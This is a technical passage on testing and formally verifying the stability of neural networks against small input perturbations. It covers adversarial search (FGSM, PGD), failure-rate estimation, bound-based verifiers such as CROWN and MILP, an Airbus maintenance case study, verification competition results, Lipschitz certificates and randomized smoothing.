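Here ℓ(x, y) is the loss when y is treated as the correct label, and ∇ₓ ℓ is its gradient with respect to the input. The tester computes this gradient at the test point, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each input value by the full radius r in the direction given by its sign. In a stability test, y is the label the model gives to x, whether or not it is correct. For a model that outputs a number, such as the landing aid, the tester uses the gradient of the output instead of the loss, and takes one step to raise the output and another from the same point to lower it.

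On the linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst case, a shift of 0.5, in one step. It only approximates the worst case for a neural network, because the network's gradient changes with the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the FGSM direction than along random ones. These findings count against the theory that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, even though that theory led to a working method, FGSM.

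Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking many small steps:

1. Start at the test point or at a random point in its neighbourhood.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every input value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. If any value is now more than r from where it began, or outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
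4. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out, then try again from another starting point.

With r = 0.03, for example, a pixel that started at 0.50 and has reached 0.532 is reduced to 0.53. The ISO/IEC draft lists both FGSM and PGD as ways to measure how often a model fails under a fixed maximum perturbation.

The extra steps can matter a lot. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM. The network correctly labelled 87% of unaltered test images, but only 0.01% of those altered by PGD.

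### When a search finds nothing

A counterexample is conclusive because anyone can run the model on it and check the output. A search that finds none may still have missed one. PGD, for example, moves uphill from its starting point, so it can stop at a local maximum that is within the tolerance and miss a higher one elsewhere in the neighbourhood that exceeds it.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on the most damaging of a set of random perturbations. The network still classified 41.8% of test images correctly after ten steps of PGD, and 33.5% after twenty. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a different measure of how close the label is to changing, reduced its accuracy to zero. A tester using only PGD would have reported that the network withstood attack on a third of the images.

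*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't help find adversarial examples even though the examples still exist. This happens, for example, in a model that rounds its inputs before processing them. Its output stays constant until an input changes enough to round to a different value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

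Masking can be accidental. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities, and when a model is very confident, the top probability can be so close to 1 that its computed gradient rounds to zero. Searching on the scores instead avoids this. Comparing PGD with random sampling also helps. If random sampling finds a counterexample in a neighbourhood where PGD found none, this suggests that the gradients are misleading or that the PGD search was too short.

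An unsuccessful search is more informative when it uses more steps, more starting points and a wider range of attacks, but it is still not a proof. The distance to the closest counterexample found is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one that exists, and guaranteeing stability requires a lower limit.

### Estimating the local Lipschitz constant

The local Lipschitz constant would give that lower limit. Suppose the top score exceeds a rival score by g at the test point, and L is the local Lipschitz constant of this gap. The input then has to move at least g/L before the rival score can overtake the top one, provided that this distance lies within the region where L holds.

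One way to estimate L is to sample pairs of inputs and take the steepest slope between any pair. Another is to sample single inputs and take the largest gradient norm, which measures the gradient's overall size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of these methods, explains that L is the least upper bound of the gradient norms in the region. For a model with several outputs, the gradients form a matrix, the Jacobian, whose norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a small change in the input.

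The norm has to match how distance is measured. If distance is the largest change in any input, the right norm is the sum of the absolute slopes. For the linear model, this sum is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 at every point, which gives the exact safe distance, 0.2 / 50 = 0.004.

Slopes between random pairs give much worse estimates on the same model. Moving every input by 0.01 at random typically gives a slope of about 0.016 / 0.01 = 1.6, and even the steepest slope from 10,000 such moves would probably be only about 6. The estimated safe distance would then be 0.033, which is eight times too large.

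A neural network's gradient varies across the neighbourhood, so the sampled gradient norms can also all be below the true maximum. The largest one is therefore only a lower bound on L, and dividing g by it can overstate the safe distance. In the earlier example with a spike at 1.05, finding only gentle slopes, however many, would not have proved that L was less than 14. The next section explains methods that give guaranteed upper bounds.

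### CLEVER

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to correct this shortfall with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. Their score, CLEVER, uses the pattern of the largest gradients in many samples to estimate how large a gradient could get, even if no sample includes the maximum.

For each rival label, they drew 1,024 random points around the test point, computed the gradient norm of the score gap at each, and recorded the largest. They did this 500 times. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a definite upper end, to the 500 maxima and used that end as the estimate of L. Dividing the score gap by this estimate gives a value for each rival label, and the smallest value is the image's CLEVER score. The procedure needs 512,000 gradients per rival label,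 which is feasible even for large networks.

The curve fitted the maxima well for nearly all the images, and the scores were far more plausible than those from an older method that used slopes between pairs of points. On one small CIFAR-10 network, the older method implied that changes of up to 0.148 per pixel were safe on average, but an attack succeeded with an average change of 0.023. The average CLEVER score was 0.005, which is below the attack's average.

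Even so, some of the scores were certainly too high. For the image classifier Inception-v3, up to 25% of images, depending on the target label, had a score larger than the distance to a counterexample the researchers had already found, compared with at most 4% for two other large networks. Weng and colleagues note that the differences for Inception-v3 were fairly small, but they were not small for every network. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the most likely rival label was 0.599, while an attack had found counterexamples at an average distance of 0.262. These comparisons reveal an overestimate only when an attack found a counterexample at a distance smaller than the score, so the true number of overestimates could be higher.

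Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His main example is a sensitive network with a staircase function in front of it that rounds each input to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects what the network does, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The slope is zero at all of CLEVER's samples, so the network looks perfectly stable.

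CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none because its steps are vertical. Goodfellow therefore made the constant finite by replacing each vertical step with a steep ramp. Narrower ramps are steeper, but a random sample is less likely to land on one. If the ramps take up a millionth of the input range, their slope is a million times that of the unrounded function, but a random value of a single input has only a one-in-a-million chance of landing on one. He also warned that numerical rounding inside an ordinary network can hide gradients in the same way, and that CLEVER does not indicate when this happens.

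Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they had designed CLEVER for people who have full access to the network and know how it processes its inputs. Such a person can ignore a rounding step when computing gradients and treat its output as if it were the original input. They also pointed out that CLEVER avoids the problem of saturated probabilities by using the raw scores.

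They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 photographs. The average score for the most likely rival label was 0.142 without rounding, 0.102 when they reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so these two forms of masking did not inflate the score.

The reply deals well with a staircase that the tester knows about, but not with flat regions or numerical errors that nobody has noticed. CLEVER also remains an estimate, because the samples can all miss a steep region, and a curve that fits the 500 maxima well does not rule this out. The ISO/IEC draft recommends scores of this kind for comparing models but not as an absolute measure of one model. Even a comparison can mislead if one of the models masks its gradients.

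### Failure rates and the rule of three

Random sampling is the natural way to measure a failure rate, though it is poor at finding the worst case. Let p be the probability that a random perturbation of a test point breaks the tolerance. If the tester makes n independent draws, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the tester sees none, setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

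With no failures in 10,000 draws, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million draws without a failure, or about 47 million if there is one failure.

Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra samples. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, use a method whose sample size grows in proportion to (1/p) · log(1/δ), where p is the target rate and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. The rule of three scales the same way. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of clean draws needed from 30 million to 69 million, while a target rate ten times lower requires ten times as many draws.

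Thirty million draws may be feasible for one test point. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reports that 5 million draws took about an hour on an image network with 2 million parameters, so 30 million would have taken about six hours. To estimate the rate over the whole operational design domain, however, the tester has to draw a new test point with each new perturbation, and frames from the same flight do not count as independent.

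A failure rate of one in ten million per frame is higher than it sounds. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 frames an hour, so a model that processes every frame would fail about once every 93 hours on average.

### Multilevel splitting

To estimate how often very rare failures occur, Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, a method physicists developed in the 1950s to study how particles pass through shielding. It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones.

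The method needs a number s that measures how close an input is to failing. For a classifier, s can be the highest rival score minus the score of the original label, so a failure occurs when s reaches zero. Webb and colleagues started with 10,000 random perturbations and kept the tenth with the highest s. They copied these survivors until they had 10,000 again, then moved each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that took s below the survivors' lowest value. This gave them a varied set of inputs, all closer to failure. They repeated the process until s reached zero.

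Multiplying the fractions gives an estimate of the failure rate. If seven rounds each keep a tenth of the samples, the estimate is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. For a failure ten times rarer, the method needs one more round, whereas plain sampling would need ten times as many draws. The method also produces counterexamples that developers can inspect.

Webb and colleagues tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had specified 500 properties for this network, and exact methods had shown that 172 of them had counterexamples and the other 328 had none. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no counterexample for 8 of the 172. Splitting found one for all 172, usually in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Where failures were common enough for both methods to measure, the two estimates agreed closely.

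Splitting can give a biased estimate if the random steps do not spread the copies out enough, since they begin as duplicates. The rule of three does not apply to such samples, so Webb and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times to see how much the estimate varied. Repeated runs can still give similar wrong estimates if they all miss the same region. This is most likely when failures are isolated, because splitting relies on s rising gradually on the way to them. In the earlier example, s would rise little or not at all before the spike at 1.05.

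If there are no counterexamples, splitting would go on forever, so the tester has to choose a probability at which to stop. A result of zero means only that the estimate fell below this limit. The ISO/IEC draft therefore calls such methods "not sound", meaning they cannot guarantee the absence of failures.

### Recent results on probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model withstands a random perturbation of its input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a compromise between average accuracy, which can hide brittle behaviour, and worst-case robustness, which can be too strict.

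Zhang and colleagues built PRBench to compare 229 models on this measure, across seven datasets and ten network designs. One of its CIFAR-10 networks, trained in the ordinary way, kept the correct label on 97.6% of draws when each pixel changed by a random amount of up to 0.03, but PGD found a counterexample for essentially every test image. At a noise level of 0.1, the network kept its label on 61.7% of draws, and at 0.12 on 47.1%.

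PRBench also reports the share of images whose failure rate is at or below a chosen limit, because an average like 97.6% does not show how failures are spread across images. For the ordinary network at 0.03, 89.8% of images had a failure rate of no more than 1%, and the other tenth accounted for most of the failures. Both measures exclude images that the network labelled wrongly to begin with.

Zhang and colleagues show in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* that a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. They compared several ways of training the same CIFAR-10 network, including a new one that gives less weight to the most extreme perturbations.

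| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under PGD | Survives random noise at 0.1 | Survives random noise at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| On PGD images | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| New method | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

Which network is more stable depends on the kind of perturbation. The new method gives the best results under random noise, but the network trained on PGD images does much better under PGD. The results were similar for a larger network on CIFAR-100, where the new method raised survival at 0.2 from 59.0% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 24.0% to 17.3%.

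All these rates are also far from what a safety-critical system might need. The best of the ten CIFAR-10 networks that PRBench compares in detail survived 99.68% of draws at 0.03, which is about one failure in 310. A tester can detect failures that common with a few thousand draws. Multilevel splitting is useful only for much more stable models or much smaller perturbations.

### Choosing between a worst case and a rate

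The linear model with 1,000 inputs fails a worst-case test but passes a test with random perturbations. Its margin before the label changes is 0.2. The worst perturbation of 0.01 per input reduces the margin to −0.3, so the model is not stable. Under random perturbations of the same size, the margin stays above about 0.12 in all but one draw in ten million. Anderson and Sojoudi define robustness levels as the margin that remains in the worst case or with a stated probability. The two levels are the same when that probability is 100%.

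They argue that worst-case analysis is too conservative for random noise, and that a high-probability guarantee may fail completely against an attacker. Webb and colleagues likewise say that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. An attacker can use PGD to search for failures even when they occur at a rate of only one in 10^34.

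Worst-case analysis can also be appropriate when there is no attacker. Sensor noise changes with every frame, so a bad draw lasts for only one frame. A scratch or smear on the lens stays in place, and if it produces a counterexample, the error may persist for the whole approach. A low failure rate per draw is therefore not very reassuring when a single draw may last that long.

A failure rate is more useful than a worst-case test when perturbations arise by chance and the system can tolerate occasional errors. Anderson and Sojoudi cite a guide from the International Organization for Standardization, which states that safety is never absolute and the aim should be tolerable risk. For a large network, a worst-case test is almost certain to find a counterexample, but developers cannot tell from its existence alone whether it will occur every minute or once in a thousand years.

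Any rate depends on the distribution from which the tester draws perturbations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced uniform noise with Gaussian noise at the same nominal level of 0.1, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's survival rate fell from 61.7% to 44.2%.

Sampling uniformly from a high-dimensional ball tests almost only perturbations close to the maximum size. In 1,000 dimensions, 99.996% of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius. The resulting failure rate therefore gives little information about smaller perturbations, which may be much more common in use.

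Whether noise is independent between pixels matters even more. Suppose every weight in the linear model is +0.05. Independent noise still shifts the score by about 0.016, and a tester who used only that noise would conclude that failures practically never happen. But if a cloud passes in front of the sun and lowers every input by 0.01, the score drops by 0.5, which is the worst case for changes of that size, and the label changes.

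The best remedy is to sample real perturbations, for example by recording a camera's noise on a fixed target. Anderson and Sojoudi's method suits this because it needs samples from the noise distribution but no formula for it. However, a thousand independent recordings with no failures only give an upper bound of 0.003 on the failure probability, and reusing them does not improve it. To reach one in ten million, the tester will usually have to fit a noise model to the recordings and sample from that. The result then depends on how well the noise model describes extreme noise, which a thousand recordings contain very little of.

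## Proving that no nearby input breaks the requirement

A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. A proof has to cover every input in the neighbourhood, and there are far too many to test one at a time. Verification methods therefore calculate with sets of inputs. They usually compute a set that contains every output the neighbourhood can produce, and perhaps some that it cannot. If every output in that set is within the tolerance, the model is stable at the test point.

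### Interval bounds

A very small network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The step max(0, z), known as a ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The test point is (1, 0), where y = 0. Each input can move by up to 0.1, and the tolerance is 0.3.

Interval bounds give a lower and upper limit for each quantity in the network, calculated layer by layer from the inputs. Since x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2. These values are positive, so h₁ and h₂ have the same range. The lower bound on y is then 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the upper bound is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This range is wider than the tolerance allows, so the proof fails.

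The network is nevertheless stable. For y to reach 0.4, x₁ would have to be 1.1 in the first neuron and 0.9 in the second at the same time. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same inputs. Writing each neuron as a linear formula in the inputs preserves this dependence. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout the neighbourhood, so y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂. The output therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which is narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

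Interval bounds cost only about as much as running the network twice, but the overestimate tends to grow with every layer.

### Linear bounds and CROWN

If the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative, no single linear formula describes its output, so CROWN, a widely used method, bounds the output between two straight lines.

Suppose each input of the small network can move by 0.6, and the tolerance is 1.25. Then x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between −0.2 and 2.2. For any z in that range,

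z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (11/12) × (z + 0.2).

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. To find the highest possible y, CROWN uses the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂:

y ≤ (11/12) × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) − (x₁ + x₂).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1.3 when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.6. By symmetry, the lower bound on y is −1.3. Interval arithmetic would give a range of −2.2 to 2.2, and the true range is −1.2 to 1.2.

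In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a talk on Airbus's work, says this backward pass takes at least as much computation as a gradient. A forward version takes about as much computation as running the network but is less accurate.

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so the lower line does not have to be z. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the result. In the example, the best slope is 11/12, which lowers the bound from 1.3 to about 1.28. That is still above the tolerance of 1.25, so the bound does not prove that the network is stable, even though it is.

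### Exact solvers

The remaining error comes from not knowing whether each ReLU is on (its input is positive) or off. Branch and bound removes it by considering the cases separately:

- If both neurons are on, y = −2x₂, which lies between −1.2 and 1.2.
- If only h₁ is on, y = x₁ − x₂. Since h₂ is off, x₁ is at most −x₂, so y is at most −2x₂, which is at most 1.2.
- If only h₂ is on, the same argument with the signs reversed shows that y is at least −1.2.
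- Both neurons cannot be off, because x₁ would have to be zero or less and it is at least 0.4.

In every case y is within the tolerance, which completes the proof. For networks with few inputs, a solver can also split the neighbourhood into smaller boxes and bound each one.

A network with 330 hidden neurons has 2^330, or about 10^99, combinations of on and off neurons. Solvers can skip most of them because many neurons cannot switch within a small neighbourhood of the input, and a linear bound often settles many combinations at once. The running time can still grow very quickly with the number of neurons that can switch.

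Another approach is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which a general-purpose solver handles linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the tester adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and writes the output h as

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and setting δ = 0 forces h = 0, so these constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The tester then uses the solver to search the neighbourhood for an input whose output breaks the tolerance. The solver either finds such an input or proves that there is none.

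MILP and branch and bound are complete methods, meaning they always settle the question given enough time. Intervals and CROWN are incomplete. They can prove that a model is stable, but when they fail, the model may be stable or unstable. Both kinds are sound, meaning they never certify a neighbourhood that contains a counterexample, provided the software has no errors and the arithmetic is exact.

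### The Airbus study

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, combined search, CROWN and an exact solver on an industrial problem. Maintenance programmes often assume that all the aircraft in a fleet have similar histories, and plan for the worst case. Tailoring the programme to each aircraft could save money, but requires knowing the stresses on its parts throughout its flights, and the simulations that calculate them are too slow. Airbus has therefore trained neural networks to imitate the simulations.

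The networks take 216 loads as input and predict 81 stresses. Each has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons. The requirement lets every load vary independently by up to 5% of its value and sets the tolerance for each stress by its size:

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10,

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 × |fᵢ(x)| if |fᵢ(x)| > 10.

The team calls this requirement the "bow tie" because, on a graph, the small stresses form the knot and the larger ones form the wings. A network is stable at a test point only if all 81 stresses stay within their tolerances.

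Airbus used to check stability by sampling random inputs near each test point. The new procedure starts with projected gradient descent (PGD), a stepwise search for nearby inputs that push any stress above its upper limit or below its lower one. CROWN then tries to prove stability at the points where PGD found no such input, and a MILP solver decides the points CROWN can't prove stable. The team ran the procedure on 1,000 test points with two networks, one trained for two epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 500.

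| | 2-epoch network | 500-epoch network |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by search | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The three stages together were 16 times faster than the exact solver on the 2-epoch network and three times faster on the 500-epoch network. Most of the time saved on the 2-epoch network came from the search. Without the search, the run took 267 seconds because the exact solver had to find the 442 counterexamples itself. Leaving out CROWN raised the total only to 19.8 seconds, since the exact solver calculates some bounds itself before it starts branching. CROWN mattered more on the 500-epoch network, where leaving it out raised the total to 580 seconds.

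The exact solver found no counterexample that the search had missed, so 20 steps of PGD were enough to identify every unstable test point for these networks. Establishing this required the proofs. Ducoffe and colleagues caution that more stable models may need stronger attacks.

Longer training did not make the network more stable, and it made the proofs harder. On the longer-trained network, the exact solver took about 13 seconds for each of the 23 points that CROWN left unresolved, compared with about one second for each of the four on the 2-epoch network.

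Both networks, which Airbus describes as research prototypes, fail the requirement at about 44% of the test points. Some of these failures may come from the requirement rather than the networks. If a stress of 20 is the sum of a contribution of 100 from one load and −80 from another, moving both loads by 5% in the worst directions gives 105 − 76 = 29. The true stress has changed by 45%, so even a perfect model would fail. The tolerance also drops abruptly at the edge of the knot, from 1 for a stress of 10 to 0.505 for a stress of 10.1, and nearly all the counterexamples involved stresses above 10.

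Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking into looser limits. Like any tolerance, these should be based on what the maintenance decisions can absorb, not on what the current networks meet.

### The ForMuLA project

The aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have also applied these methods to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project's April 2023 report, reports concrete evidence that formal methods can help verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It identifies the size of the models that the tools can handle as the main challenge.

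Collins had already released three networks of this kind as a public benchmark in 2022. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The benchmark tests stability and other properties, such as whether the estimate moves in the right direction when a reading steadily worsens. The stability tests change 2 to 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40%, so they provide little evidence about stability under noise that affects every sensor reading at once.

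### The size of network within reach

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures the tools' progress. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a requirement and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets.

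The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems and had no wrong answers. A deliberately simple entry that tried only PGD and then CROWN with and without optimised slopes solved 1,551 problems, a little under half of the total.

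The table gives the winner's results on six sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining useful life (Collins) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of +1 or −1 | about 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
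| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, some problems took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186, with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

A network's size is only one of the things that make it hard to verify. The tool proved all 18 problems for a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers contain nonlinear steps that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to enclose between straight lines. The size of the neighbourhood also matters, and some of the 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. The CIFAR-100 and transformer problem sets exclude problems that CROWN could easily prove, so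 the tools would do better on a random sample of images.

Certification can be slow even for networks trained to make it easy. In one group of problems, drawn from six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 test images, including 14% of those for one classifier. Training for certifiability also lowered accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel classified 57% of unaltered test images correctly, and its correct label was certified on 35% of the test images.

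The competition included no large language models. Anyone who needs guarantees for a very large network has to accept a weaker kind of certificate.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a certificate with very little calculation. As before, the safe distance is the margin (the gap between the top score and the next highest) divided by the fastest rate at which a gap between two scores can shrink. If L is an upper bound for the classifier's whole list of scores, with Euclidean distance for both inputs and scores, that rate is at most √2 × L. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of

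R = margin / (√2 × L).

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 3, the safe distance is 0.14.

The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. ReLUs can be left out of the product because they never stretch a change. In the small network from the start of the section, each layer stretches a change by at most √2, so L is at most 2. The corners of the original neighbourhood are 0.1 × √2 = 0.141 from the test point, so y can change by at most 0.283, which is within the tolerance of 0.3.

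The product works well there because the network has only two layers. It is exact only if every layer receives a change in the direction that layer stretches most, which hardly ever happens in a deep network. If each of 20 layers stretches the changes it receives by two thirds of its maximum, the product is over 3,000 times too high, and the certified distance is over 3,000 times too small.

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every network. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, get tighter upper bounds by considering only the inputs near the test point. Their algorithm goes through the network one layer at a time:

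1. It uses the bound for the layers so far to work out the range of each neuron's input within the neighbourhood.
2. From that range it finds the lowest and highest slope the neuron can have. A ReLU's slope is 0 or 1 in general, but it must be 1 if the input stays between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. It uses these slopes to solve a small optimisation problem, which gives the bound that it passes to the next layer.

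Earlier methods of comparable accuracy solved one large problem for the whole network, and their running time rose steeply with the number of layers. The new method's running time rises only in proportion to the number of layers. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the result is always a valid upper bound on the true constant and that a narrower range of slopes never loosens it. For very small neighbourhoods, the bound came close to the norm of the Jacobian at the test point. The true constant cannot be lower than that norm, so the bound could not have been much tighter. The method covers only standard feedforward networks, and the smaller test networks had only 5 inputs and at most 25 layers of 60 neurons.

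### A check that every network passes

A bound on how far the outputs can move certifies a label only when compared with the margin. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) demonstrates this with EEGNet, a 2,484-parameter network that uses brain signals to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. Its average accuracy across nine people was 59.4%.

Bindra multiplied the layers' bounds to get L, and found that no tested perturbation of size r moved the outputs by more than L × r. But when PGD perturbed the signals by up to 0.25, accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points, to about 34%.

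If L is a valid upper bound, the check passes for every network, however unstable its labels are. The relevant test is whether the margin exceeds √2 × L × r. No trial met that condition at any perturbation size above zero, so no label was ever certified as stable against a perturbation, and the paper's title is a little unfair to certificates.

Bindra attributes the gap partly to the loose value of L and suggests local bounds as a remedy. These could help only to some extent, because PGD changed the network's label on roughly 43% of the trials it had classified correctly, and no sound method can certify those labels. A reader assessing someone else's evidence needs to know the share of test points whose label is certified, not just whether the certificate "passed".

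### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most common label. The method doesn't require analysing the network's internals, and *MACER* (2020) notes that it works with any network design.

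Let p₁ be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the top label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that g keeps its label within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. Since p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, testers can use a simpler formula, which *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes as slightly looser:

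R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

For example, if σ is 0.25 and p₁ is at least 90%, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and the radius is 0.32.

The formula holds because the noise around two nearby inputs overlaps. If the top label has probability p₁ and the input moves by a distance d, that probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. If the probability starts at 90% and σ = 0.25, it is still at least 68% after a move of 0.2 and at least 50% after a move of 0.32. No other label can overtake the top one before the move reaches 0.32, even if f is very erratic.

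The tester has to estimate p₁ by sampling, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p₁ is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Because perfect agreement gives no more than this, *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the largest achievable radius at around 4σ. Larger radii need more noise, which also makes the images harder to classify. When σ rose 25-fold in that paper's experiment on CIFAR-10, from 0.12 to 3.00, the average radius for correctly classified images grew about fivefold, from 0.34 to 1.80.

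A radius of 0.32 is small for a large image. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical photograph, each value can change by only 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of one brightness level. The certificate also covers a change of 0.32 to a single value, so it is better suited to small local changes than to a requirement that lets every pixel vary.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so someone who installs f instead has no guarantee. Using g means running the network many times for every input, which may be too slow for a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

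### Other inputs and other perturbations

All these certificates apply to one test point at a time. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their method verifies a finite number of points, not a continuous region of inputs. The results can only be extended to other inputs statistically. The 2-epoch network was stable at 558 of 1,000 points. If those points are an independent random sample of the loads in service, the network is probably stable at between 53% and 59% of all such loads, but this estimate does not show whether it is stable at a particular new input.

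A fast method can check new inputs as they arrive. CROWN took 3.4 seconds to check 1,000 points on the 500-epoch network, or about three milliseconds each, so a deployed system could flag every prediction that CROWN cannot certify.

Networks with very few inputs are an exception, because a proof can cover their whole range of operation. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, tools had to determine whether a safety property holds for every possible state, for 12 control networks with two to six inputs. Three tools settled all 12, proving the property for six networks and refuting it for the other six.

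The neighbourhoods are also simple, usually a box that gives each input its own range. A box describes movement poorly. In the competition's MetaRoom problems, a camera moves or turns slightly in a room, and the box contains every combination of the values each pixel can take during the movement. Many of those combinations are images the camera could never record. To keep the box small enough, the problems use movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025°. A camera mount that tilts by 2° in turbulence rotates about 8,000 times as far.

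Testers can instead put a second network in front of the classifier to generate the perturbed images. Another set of problems uses this method for sheared handwritten digits, and several tools solved all 72. The proof covers only images that the generating network can produce, so its usefulness also depends on how realistic those images are.

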